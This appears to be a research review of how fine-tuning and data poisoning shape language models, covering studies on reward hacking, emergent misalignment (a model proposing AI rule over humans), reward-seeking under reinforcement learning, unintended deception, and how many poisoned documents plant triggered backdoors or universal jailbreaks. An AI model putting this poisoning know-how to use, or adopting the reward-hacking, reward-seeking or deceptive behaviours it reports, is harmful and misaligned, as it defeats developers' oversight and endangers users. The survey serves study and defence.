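A model may keep its older knowledge even when it can defend a newly taught claim against challenges. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable because it helps developers find those flaws. The model defended this view under hostile questioning and in debate. The researchers then rewarded it for hacking coding tasks, which tends to make models behave badly in other ways. They had hoped the documents would prevent this, but the model scored between 0.37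 and 0.55 on their measure of bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't seen the documents.

A different set of about 19,000 documents did have the intended effect. These documents said that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model didn't seem to make. After the same kind of training, the model gave significantly more consequence-based reasons when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. However, they tested one model and one training environment, and the two sets of documents differed in other ways besides whether the association was new.

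This training can also make models more willing to accept invented things in general. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model on documents about AI systems with unusual habits. The model's estimate of the probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%, and its estimate for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. A model that comes to accept one false claim may therefore have become worse at telling fact from fiction.

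The added confusion about made-up names probably isn't the main reason the taught claims take hold. Nutter and colleagues also trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting changes to the finished chat model. In a test with five false facts, this method scored 82 out of 100 for belief, compared with 93 for training the chat model directly, but it avoided 73% of the added confusion. Putting a tag before each document, as *Believe It or Not* did, also removed much of the confusion.

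### Facts with known neighbours

If conflicting knowledge weakens a claim, related knowledge that fits the claim might protect it. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with true facts, starting with 995 questions that a model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading text to the prompt cut the model's accuracy to 33.8%. In one example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when told that other AI agents had given that name. Repeated correct answers don't reliably show how firmly a model holds a fact.

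Xu and colleagues instead measured how well the model knew neighbouring facts. For Viana, these might include other parts of his career. They gathered about eight neighbours for each of 2,000 facts and calculated a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief:

score = p(target) × [p(n₁) × p(n₂) × … × p(nₘ)]^(1/m)

p(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p(n₁) to p(nₘ) are the same figures for its m neighbours. The exponent keeps the score from falling just because a fact has more neighbours. If the model always answers the main question and four of its eight neighbours correctly, and answers the other four correctly half the time, the score is 0.71.

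The researchers then selected facts that each model had always gotten right and compared those with the highest and lowest scores. In this test, other AI agents gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person.

| Model | Accuracy lost, lowest-scoring 35% of facts | Accuracy lost, highest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
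| Qwen3 Thinking, 30B | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Facts with well-known neighbours were more robust in all four models, and the gap in robustness showed no clear trend across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But this is a correlation and, like Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, it can't separate the effect of connectedness from that of frequency.

Xu and colleagues also tried to make new facts more robust with a method they call Structure-Aware Training. They first taught a model 100 facts using reworded questions and answers, and saved a fixed copy of the model. They then placed either related information or general background text before each question, and trained the model to give the same answers as the copy did without that text.

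| Training method | Accuracy without misleading text | Accuracy with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions and answers | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions and answers with supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

The paper describes the improvement as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%, which matches the gap in percentage points between the new method and the two alternatives under misleading text. The reduction is larger when measured by the accuracy lost when that text appears. The new method lost 32 points, compared with 62 for reworded questions and 52 for supporting evidence.

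It's less clear that knowledge of neighbouring facts caused the improvement. Structure-Aware Training trains the model to keep its answer when other text comes first, which is also what the test requires. Training on supporting evidence comes closer to teaching the neighbouring facts themselves, and it raised accuracy under misleading text by only 2.5 points over simple rewording.

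## How a stance taught on one subject spreads to others

A false baking temperature has implications for ovens and kitchens, so a model that learns it may also change its answers about them. Fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects with no logical link to the training data. For example, people who support lower taxes often hold similar views on prison sentences and country music, even though supporting lower taxes doesn't imply either view. A model trained on their writing could learn which views usually occur together.

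### Two hundred questions about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether a stance taught on one subject spreads to others in OpenAI's chat model GPT-4.1. They had another company's model write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions. The right-leaning answers favoured free markets and were sceptical of government intervention. All the answers were in dry academic prose, and the instructions banned mentions of parties and politicians as well as partisan vocabulary. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

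The copies answered about 500 prompts, most of them on subjects far from economics, and a judge model scored each answer on a scale from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). Outside economics, the right-leaning copy's answers shifted an average of 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning copy's shifted an average of 0.168 to the left. The largest shifts were on political subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, but answers about cultural taste, holidays and food also shifted.

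Several checks support the direction of these shifts. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Three other judge models, two of them from other companies, gave almost the same pattern of scores, and so did a test in which the models picked option A or B. The copies also stayed within one percentage point of the original model on school mathematics, so the training hadn't broadly damaged them.

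The size of the effect is less certain. On an existing set of opinion survey questions, the original model's partisan score of +0.05 fell only to +0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to +0.07 after left-leaning training. Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and found average shifts of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. If the copy trained on those answers were the baseline instead of the original model, GPT-4.1's rightward shift would be smaller and its leftward shift larger.

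Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned on smaller datasets that a company might use. One contained business and finance advice, and another workplace advice that tended to attribute individual complaints to wider structures.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Business advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
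| Business advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice, left-leaning | 50 | +0.152 |

Fewer than a third as many examples produced about three quarters of the shift or more. The sets differ in content as well as size, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples, but it shows that a stance doesn't need many examples to spread. Diluting the examples had more effect than using fewer of them. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original on all ten political and social categories, while the right-leaning copy differed significantly on only two.

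Another test measured how extreme the models' answers were, from 0 to 1, on 85 prompts that invited hard-right views and 85 that invited hard-left ones. The original model scored 0.09 on the hard-right prompts and 0.11 on the hard-left ones. The right-leaning economics copy scored 0.28 and 0.31, and the left-leaning copy scored 0.17 and 0.37. The right-leaning copy's large increase on the hard-left prompts is odd. It may have given extreme right-wing answers to them, or it may have become more likely to go along with any leading question. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, so the extreme answers are weaker evidence of a spreading ideology than the average shifts are.

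### Views that already go together

Fine-tuning on answers that never mentioned politics also shifted the model's politics, as we would expect if the shifts come from associations the model already had. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 questions about music, such as what to play on a long drive. Answers that preferred country music moved the model to the right, and answers that preferred pop, indie and hip-hop moved it to the left.

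A second musical contrast, between answers that were snobbish about classical music and answers that were open to all kinds of music, had less consistent effects. The snobbish answers moved the model to the right on some subjects but to the left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that a snobbish music professor doesn't correspond neatly to right-wing politics. The result is useful evidence because a model that had only learned to move along a single left-right line wouldn't shift in both directions.

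Tone mattered even when the claims stayed the same. Rewriting the economics answers in the friendly style of a chat assistant weakened the shift. In a separate experiment on food safety, the researchers wrote three sets of answers: one accurate, one false, and one accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The judge scored how credulous the resulting models were.

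| Subject of the test | Original model's score | Change: accurate answers | Change: accurate, wellness tone | Change: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| History | 0.11 | −0.06 | +0.38 | +0.87 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
| Neutral questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The wellness tone alone made the model more credulous about history and architecture. It also made the model less likely to correct users with dangerous delusions. Its score for such pushback fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and the model trained on false answers scored 0.10. But scores on the neutral questions also changed a lot, unlike in the political experiment, so part of the change in the table may be the judge reacting to a general change of style. The pushback scores are more convincing because they concern what the model told people who needed correcting.

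Graham and colleagues also gave the original model, before fine-tuning, a prompt containing five of the training examples. On economics, this reproduced most of the shift. On other subjects, it usually moved the answers in the same direction as fine-tuning but much less, and for right-leaning economics it recovered little of the shift. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so any movement it causes must draw on associations the model already has. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen these associations, and it sometimes moved answers that the prompt had not changed.

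One association extended beyond opinions to physical directions. The researchers asked the copies 160 questions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The original model chose the "right" option (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47% of the time. Copies trained on right-leaning economics or business advice chose it 54% to 55% of the time, and those trained on left-leaning answers 39% to 42%. Answers to the east-or-west questions didn't change at all. The training answers avoided partisan vocabulary, so the model had apparently connected the economics to the political words "left" and "right" by itself, and then to their other meanings.

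These results fit the idea that a stance spreads along the links between views in pretraining text, but the experiment did not test whether changing that text would change the spread. Joshi and colleagues ran such a test on a tiny scale with their arithmetic agents. An equivalent test for politics would pretrain one model on text in which free-market writers favour long prison sentences and another on text in which they oppose them, then fine-tune both on the same economics answers.

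### Bad examples and their dose

In the best-known case, training a model on a narrow kind of harmful data made it behave harmfully more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. The trained model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a small set of questions unrelated to code, proposing, for instance, that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. Other researchers have since found the same effect in other model families and with other kinds of data, including bad medical advice.

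In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples didn't make the model broadly misaligned, because the code no longer implied anything bad about the assistant that wrote it.

Later experiments varied the proportion of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers on one subject at a time. Broad misalignment appeared once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the answers were incorrect, depending on the subject. A pattern of activity inside the model associated with toxic characters became stronger when only 5% were incorrect, in some cases while behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Honesty, a narrower outcome, can decline at a much lower proportion.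 In *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that including 1% bad examples in ordinary task data reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%.

There is therefore no single proportion of bad examples at which a narrow fault spreads. Still, the range from 25% to 75% suggests that good examples on the same subject work against the spread. An assistant that always gives bad advice is easy to recognise as malicious or careless, while one that gives it one time in ten looks more like an ordinary assistant that makes mistakes. But lowering the proportion of bad examples in a set of fixed size also lowers their number, so these mixtures can't show whether the proportion or the number matters.

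### A century recovered from bird names

This kind of spread can also happen when the training data is harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 200 names of bird species from a book published in 1838, many of them long out of use. The model then began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. When asked about recent inventions, for example, it might name the electric telegraph. Training on modern bird names had no such effect. The list contained no dates or references to telegraphs, so the model must have drawn on what it learned about the period in pretraining.

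A calculation with invented numbers shows how a few weak cues can do this. Suppose that, before training, the odds that a text comes from a nineteenth-century writer and not a modern one are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that each archaic name is three times as likely in the older writer's text. If the names are independent clues, then after n names the odds are

(1 / 1,000) × 3ⁿ

After five names, the odds that the writer is from the nineteenth century are still only about 1 to 4. After ten, they are 59 to 1. Suppose instead that the ten names are just as unusual, but each is typical of a different century. No century's odds rise by more than a factor of three, so a modern writer remains the best guess. Both lists contain ten unusual names, and they differ only in whether those names point to the same century.

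The archaic names are consistent in that they all suggest a type of writer the model already knows. This differs from the consistency of the false rules in Krestnikov's arithmetic, because no rule generates the names, and knowing nine of them doesn't help anyone work out the tenth. A new minority view might have a consistent principle and still lack the names' advantage, because the pretraining data contains no person or community for its statements to call up.

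But training doesn't literally carry out this calculation. The calculation also leaves out a modern assistant that uses old names for birds, which would fit the names perfectly and still answer questions about inventions as usual. The list alone doesn't favor the nineteenth-century writer over this assistant, so something else must explain why the model changed so broadly.

### A familiar persona or an easier rule

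One explanation is that fine-tuning selects among characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes this as the persona selection model, in which training amounts to asking what sort of assistant would produce the examples. When the examples use old bird names, a nineteenth-century author is a more familiar character than a modern assistant, because pretraining text contains many such authors who used those names and very few modern assistants who did.

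Another explanation is that training settles on the easiest solution to reach. "Give harmful advice" is simpler than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", because the narrow rule needs an exception for every other subject. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. To make a model give bad advice on only one subject, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on others. The narrow solution fitted the training data less well than the broad one, and small random changes to the model's parameters disrupted it more.

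Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions in another way, by varying the learning schedule during fine-tuning. They found no strong run in which the model fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other subjects. That agrees with the second explanation, although a failed search is weaker evidence than a measured comparison. They also found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. What the model had learned earlier therefore influenced where the misalignment appeared, as one would expect from persona selection.

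The uneven pattern of the spread is hard to explain by simplicity. If models adopted the easiest broad rule, training on right-leaning economics should move them to the right about equally on everything. But the economics copy in Graham and colleagues' experiment engaged with racial theories when a prompt presented them academically and still resisted conspiracy theories, as a particular kind of academic would. The copy trained on false food advice agreed with challenges to mainstream opinion from both the left and the right, which also looks like a recognisable type of person. Betley and colleagues' security class supports the same interpretation, since the code was identical and only its implications about the assistant changed.

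These descriptions of personas come partly from reading selected answers, and it's easy to find a character in a set of answers after the fact. Wang and colleagues found better evidence inside the models, where they could increase or reduce misalignment by strengthening or weakening the pattern associated with toxic characters. Nobody has yet shown this for the political results. Graham and colleagues say they don't really know the mechanism and propose searching for such patterns next.

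Personas can't explain everything either, since no familiar kind of person both supports free markets and prefers starboard to port. The shift in physical directions seems more likely to come from the overlapping meanings of the word "right". Another proposal is that models store many features in overlapping form, so strengthening one also strengthens those it overlaps with.

The two main explanations don't exclude each other. A persona the model already learned in pretraining may be the easiest broad solution, because fine-tuning only has to make it the default. A test to separate them would need a case where the familiar persona and the simplest rule give different answers. The mixed politics of the classical music copy is a start, but the researchers didn't design it for this. They also didn't train on a set of economics answers with half leaning left and half leaning right, which would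 have kept the subject, tone and number of examples the same while removing the consistent viewpoint.

### Variety and reinforcement learning

In the experiments so far, models imitated example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a common later stage of training, the model instead writes several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Even if the grader checks only correctness, anything else that high-scoring answers tend to share also becomes more frequent.

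Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. A trait is any property of an answer that a researcher can score, such as agreement with the user. If the way of scoring it stays fixed, the change in its average level after a training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the trait score of an answer, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each by 1.2. The others must fall to 0.95 of their old probability for the total to stay at 100%. Flattering answers now make up 24%, a rise of 4 percentage points, which equals the covariance of 0.04.

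Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small language model for correct answers to arithmetic questions. Each question included a hint from a user, and the share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. They measured how strongly incorrect hints swayed the model, and estimates from the equation closely followed the measured changes. The equation holds by definition, so the experiment couldn't have refuted it, but it showed that researchers can estimate the covariance from a limited sample of answers well enough to track a trait that the grader ignores.

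Predicting which traits will rise takes further assumptions. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework that measures the separate training pressures behind a change in a trait. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that one such trait, reward-seeking, becomes more likely as training covers a wider variety of environments (types of task, each with its grader). A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that.

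Variety in training environments could favour a strategy that works everywhere, because each local trick gets less practice. Suppose there is enough compute for 1,000 practice attempts. With one environment, the model can practise a trick that works only there up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, it can practise each local trick at most ten times. It can still practise a strategy that works in all of them 1,000 times, provided that practice in one environment carries over fully to the others. The general strategy then only has to work better than a local trick the model has barely practised, rather than one it has mastered.

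*Physics of RL* examines the conditions in more detail with a toy model. In each environment, the model either reasons about the reward or uses a local skill, and it improves at whichever it uses. Both skills can eventually become perfect, so reward-seeking doesn't win automatically. It tends to win as environments are added if it starts out stronger than local skills on average and transfers between environments at least as well as they do. The less often the model reasons about reward at the start, the more environments this takes, following roughly a power law. Unlike the calculation above, this result doesn't depend on a fixed compute limit, because the toy model trains until the skills stop improving.

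Variety should favour any habit that works widely, not only reward-seeking. That includes careful checking or honesty if graders score them well. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, though nobody would call it reward-seeking. For stances, a principle that produces good answers on many subjects should be favoured over separate opinions that each apply to one. In synthetic document finetuning, varied documents similarly helped models use a taught claim in related tasks. But learning from a grader's scores is different from learning from documents, and none of this work trains a model on political or moral views.

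Apollo Research reports that experiments with several RL pipelines and models support its framework for how traits rise and fall. The hypothesis about variety also depends on how well each strategy carries over between environments, which researchers have to measure separately. Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of RL and taught each what its grader wanted and what someone else, such as its users, wanted. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Both studies compared different amounts of RL, whereas a test of the variety hypothesis would hold the amount fixed and change the number of environments. As a first step, *Physics of RL* proposes giving a model a slight tendency to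 reason about reward, training copies on different numbers of environments, and checking whether the tendency can take over from a weaker start when there are more environments.

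## How many documents are needed to change a model: number against share

The experiments on bad advice used training mixtures of a fixed size, so the number of bad examples and their share changed together. Research on data poisoning can separate the two. A poisoned example is a training example that someone inserts to give a model a behaviour its developer doesn't want. If the number of poisoned examples determines their effect, a few hundred documents could change a model however much other text it trains on, but if their share does, the same documents will have less effect as training sets grow. The question also matters for minority viewpoints that nobody inserted deliberately.

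### The same 250 documents at every size

The main evidence that the number of documents matters more than their share comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size, and the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount as well. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and trained three models for each combination of model size, training set size and number of poisoned documents.

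The documents taught a simple backdoor, tied to a feature of the prompt called the trigger. After the trigger, the model was supposed to write gibberish. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is calculated from the probability p of each token in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. A backdoor counted as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50.

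With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the backdoor didn't take hold. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result was the same even though the share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in every model, especially with 500 documents.

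Larger models trained on more clean text, but they may also learn more from each document, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half or twice the usual text are a partial check, because they vary the amount of text fourfold at a fixed model size. Souly and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Starting the poisoning a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end made no clear difference.

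The number of poisoned examples mattered most, but their grouping during training also had some effect. A model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of its parameters. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

### Numbers in fine-tuning

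The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

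The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. By this formula, 20 poisoned examples produce a success rate of 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in a dataset of 100,000. Adding three or four poisoned examples makes up for the hundredfold increase in data. The formula is a rough description, since other equations could fit the same results and small changes to the data can produce a different formula. For the Pythia pretraining experiments, the best formula didn't include the size of the dataset at all.

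In other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share, but the number needed varied widely. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough at three sizes of training set for models that flag harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in the way an AI agent uses software tools. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. That success rate became common from about 1,000 examples.

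| Experiment | Poisoned examples needed | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 250 (100 failed) | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Bowers and colleagues | About 32 | About 8,000 to 33,000 examples |
| *SilentCall* | About 1,000 (never fewer than 750) | 795 to 3,181 clean examples, plus the poisoned ones |

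The behaviours, models and training methods all differ, so the table can't show which of these causes the variation. Training settings alone can have a large effect. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, dividing the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

Poisoned examples also differ in effectiveness. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) changed only which poisoned examples it used, keeping their number, the model, the clean data, the trigger and the target behaviour the same. Across three settings, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a poor measure of how strong the poisoning is, unless the examples are about equally effective.

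### Why clean text barely diluted the backdoor

A possible explanation is that the model matches frequencies within each context, as in the toy corpus of council flats and allotments. A rare trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, and all of them continue the same way after it. These documents are a tiny fraction of the corpus, but they make up 100% of the text containing the trigger. Adding clean text can't lower that share, because none of it contains the trigger.

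A stance on an ordinary subject does not have this protection. Suppose 250 documents take an unusual view of nuclear power, and one in every thousand ordinary documents takes the usual view.

| Ordinary documents | Those with the usual view of nuclear power | Share of the 250 on that subject | Share of the 250 after a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2.4% | 100% |
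| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.25% | 100% |

The unusual view of nuclear power would need 25,000 documents to keep a 20% share of the largest corpus. The number needed therefore grows with the corpus for this view, but not for the triggered behaviour. The Alder Group's name worked like such a trigger in the toy corpus.

The number still matters in the triggered case because a share of 100% doesn't guarantee learning. The set of 100 documents that failed was as consistent as the set of 250 that succeeded. Each document changes the model's parameters only slightly, so with too few the model never learns the connection.

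Souly and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned Llama models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. They usually refused even when the prompt contained a phrase resembling the trigger.

### When the share decides

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern for a behaviour without a trigger. They fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday requests, written with a slight bias towards a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The trained models then named the target far more often when asked about their favourites.

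In one set of experiments, Draganov and colleagues varied both the number of slanted examples and their share of the dataset. With the share held at 40%, a dataset with 2,000 slanted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 slanted and 6,000 clean. This comparison alone could mean that 2,000 examples had already had their full effect, but the researchers report that success depended on the percentage across their mixtures.

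The rest of the dataset also mattered. Answers to open-ended requests conveyed the slant well, while answers to narrow questions, such as arithmetic problems, could convey little of it. Yet slanted open-ended answers had significantly more effect when the researchers combined them with slanted answers to narrow questions than with clean answers to those questions. The clean answers may have weakened the slant, or the slanted narrow answers may have conveyed a little of it.

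The evidence from hidden biases doesn't all favour share. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a model on maths answers from another model with a hidden preference for an animal. Replacing a small part of the data with answers from an unbiased model weakened the transfer of this preference, as expected if share matters. But using fewer different examples and repeating them more often also weakened it, even though the share stayed the same. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that more data strengthened the transfer of hidden biases, including the kind in *Phantom Transfer*. If the added data carried the same bias as the rest, the number of different examples matters here too.

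### A trigger that still needed 5%

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned the data used to train a chat model on human preferences. In this kind of training, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr aimed to create a universal backdoor, one that works on any harmful request, by adding preferences that favoured harmful answers whenever a trigger was present.

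Poisoning 212 examples, or 0.5% of the data, reduced the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy when the trigger was present from about 73% to 43%. But the chat model acquired the universal backdoor only when about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 examples, was poisoned. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic required 3%.

Rando and Tramèr also trained the chat model for two passes over a dataset in which 3% of the prompts were poisoned. The model processed poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, more than in a single pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. They take this as a sign that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number.

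That comparison has two weaknesses. Training twice on the same prompts may teach less than training once on more varied ones. The chat model at a 3% share was also trained with a less corrupted reward model, whose accuracy with the trigger was 38%, compared with 28% at a 5% share. Because the dataset was always the same size, a higher share also meant more poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether 2,100 examples would still work in a dataset ten times larger.

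### Does ordinary text push back?

A reader commenting online on the work by Draganov and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile their result with the near-constant number of documents. A slant without a trigger affects all the model's answers, so every clean example trains the model against it. A backdoor affects only prompts with the trigger, so clean examples without the trigger don't weaken it. On this account, triggered behaviours should depend on the number of documents, and broad ones on their share of the training data.

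This agrees with the two main results, the arithmetic of contexts, and the experiments on bad advice described earlier, in which broad misalignment appeared only when 25% to 75% of the answers on a subject were incorrect. Those answers had no trigger, so the good advice in the same dataset directly opposed the bad.

The result at 5% is harder to explain, because it involved a trigger. One possibility is that in reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, the model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it. The threshold might reflect how often this happens in training rather than opposition from clean data. It may also be, as Rando and Tramèr suggest, that a training method that copes with frequent disagreement among human annotators also resists a small number of hostile labels.

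Training on clean data after poisoning can weaken a backdoor, even if that data never mentions the trigger. Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoors slowly weakened. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training, but the researchers don't conclude why because they had only three mixtures to compare. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, although the same number had made little difference when mixed with the poisoned examples.

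A likely reason is that every update changes parameters that the backdoor also uses. In a mixed dataset, later poisoned examples can restore the backdoor, but nothing restores it when only clean data follow. Ordinary text can therefore weaken a triggered behaviour without contradicting it.

Data that oppose the behaviour can work much faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, similar training brought it close to zero. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but they taught the model to answer in English even when the prompt suggested German. So the boundary between contexts is less strict in practice than in the table about nuclear power.

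Bowers and colleagues came closest to adding contradictory examples that resemble the trigger. When they added one correctly labelled near miss for each poisoned example, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from about 32 to 256. The ratio of near misses to poisoned examples was always one to one, so it can't explain why 256 pairs worked and fewer failed. The researchers think the model needed more examples because it had to learn a finer distinction. Clean examples can sometimes also help a model learn when a backdoor applies. In *SilentCall*, clean data kept the backdoor tied to the trigger.

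A direct test would teach the same model a preference with and without a trigger, varying the number and share of poisoned examples separately. If the proposed explanation is right, the results should depend mainly on the number of poisoned examples when there is a trigger and on their share when there isn't. A third set of runs could dilute the untriggered preference with text on unrelated subjects. If contradiction is what matters, this text should weaken the preference much less than clean answers to similar requests would. The runs would also need the same number of updates, because larger datasets usually mean longer training.

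Draganov and colleagues had most of what such a test needs. They also taught a model a preference for Catholicism that grew stronger when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. But they report this version at only one mixture, 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, so the result can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples mattered. Reagan's name also isn't a rare trigger, since the model already had many associations with it.

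### Larger models usually learn more from the same poison

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) kept the amount of data fixed and varied the model. It covered 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One kind of dataset taught models to answer dangerous requests, another taught them hostility to Joe Biden, and a third planted a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

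Larger models generally changed more. After five passes through the data, the link with size was statistically significant for dangerous answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models appeared less susceptible. Without that family, the link was significant for all three behaviours at almost every stage. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's training method may explain the difference, or that its smallest model may be unusually vulnerable.

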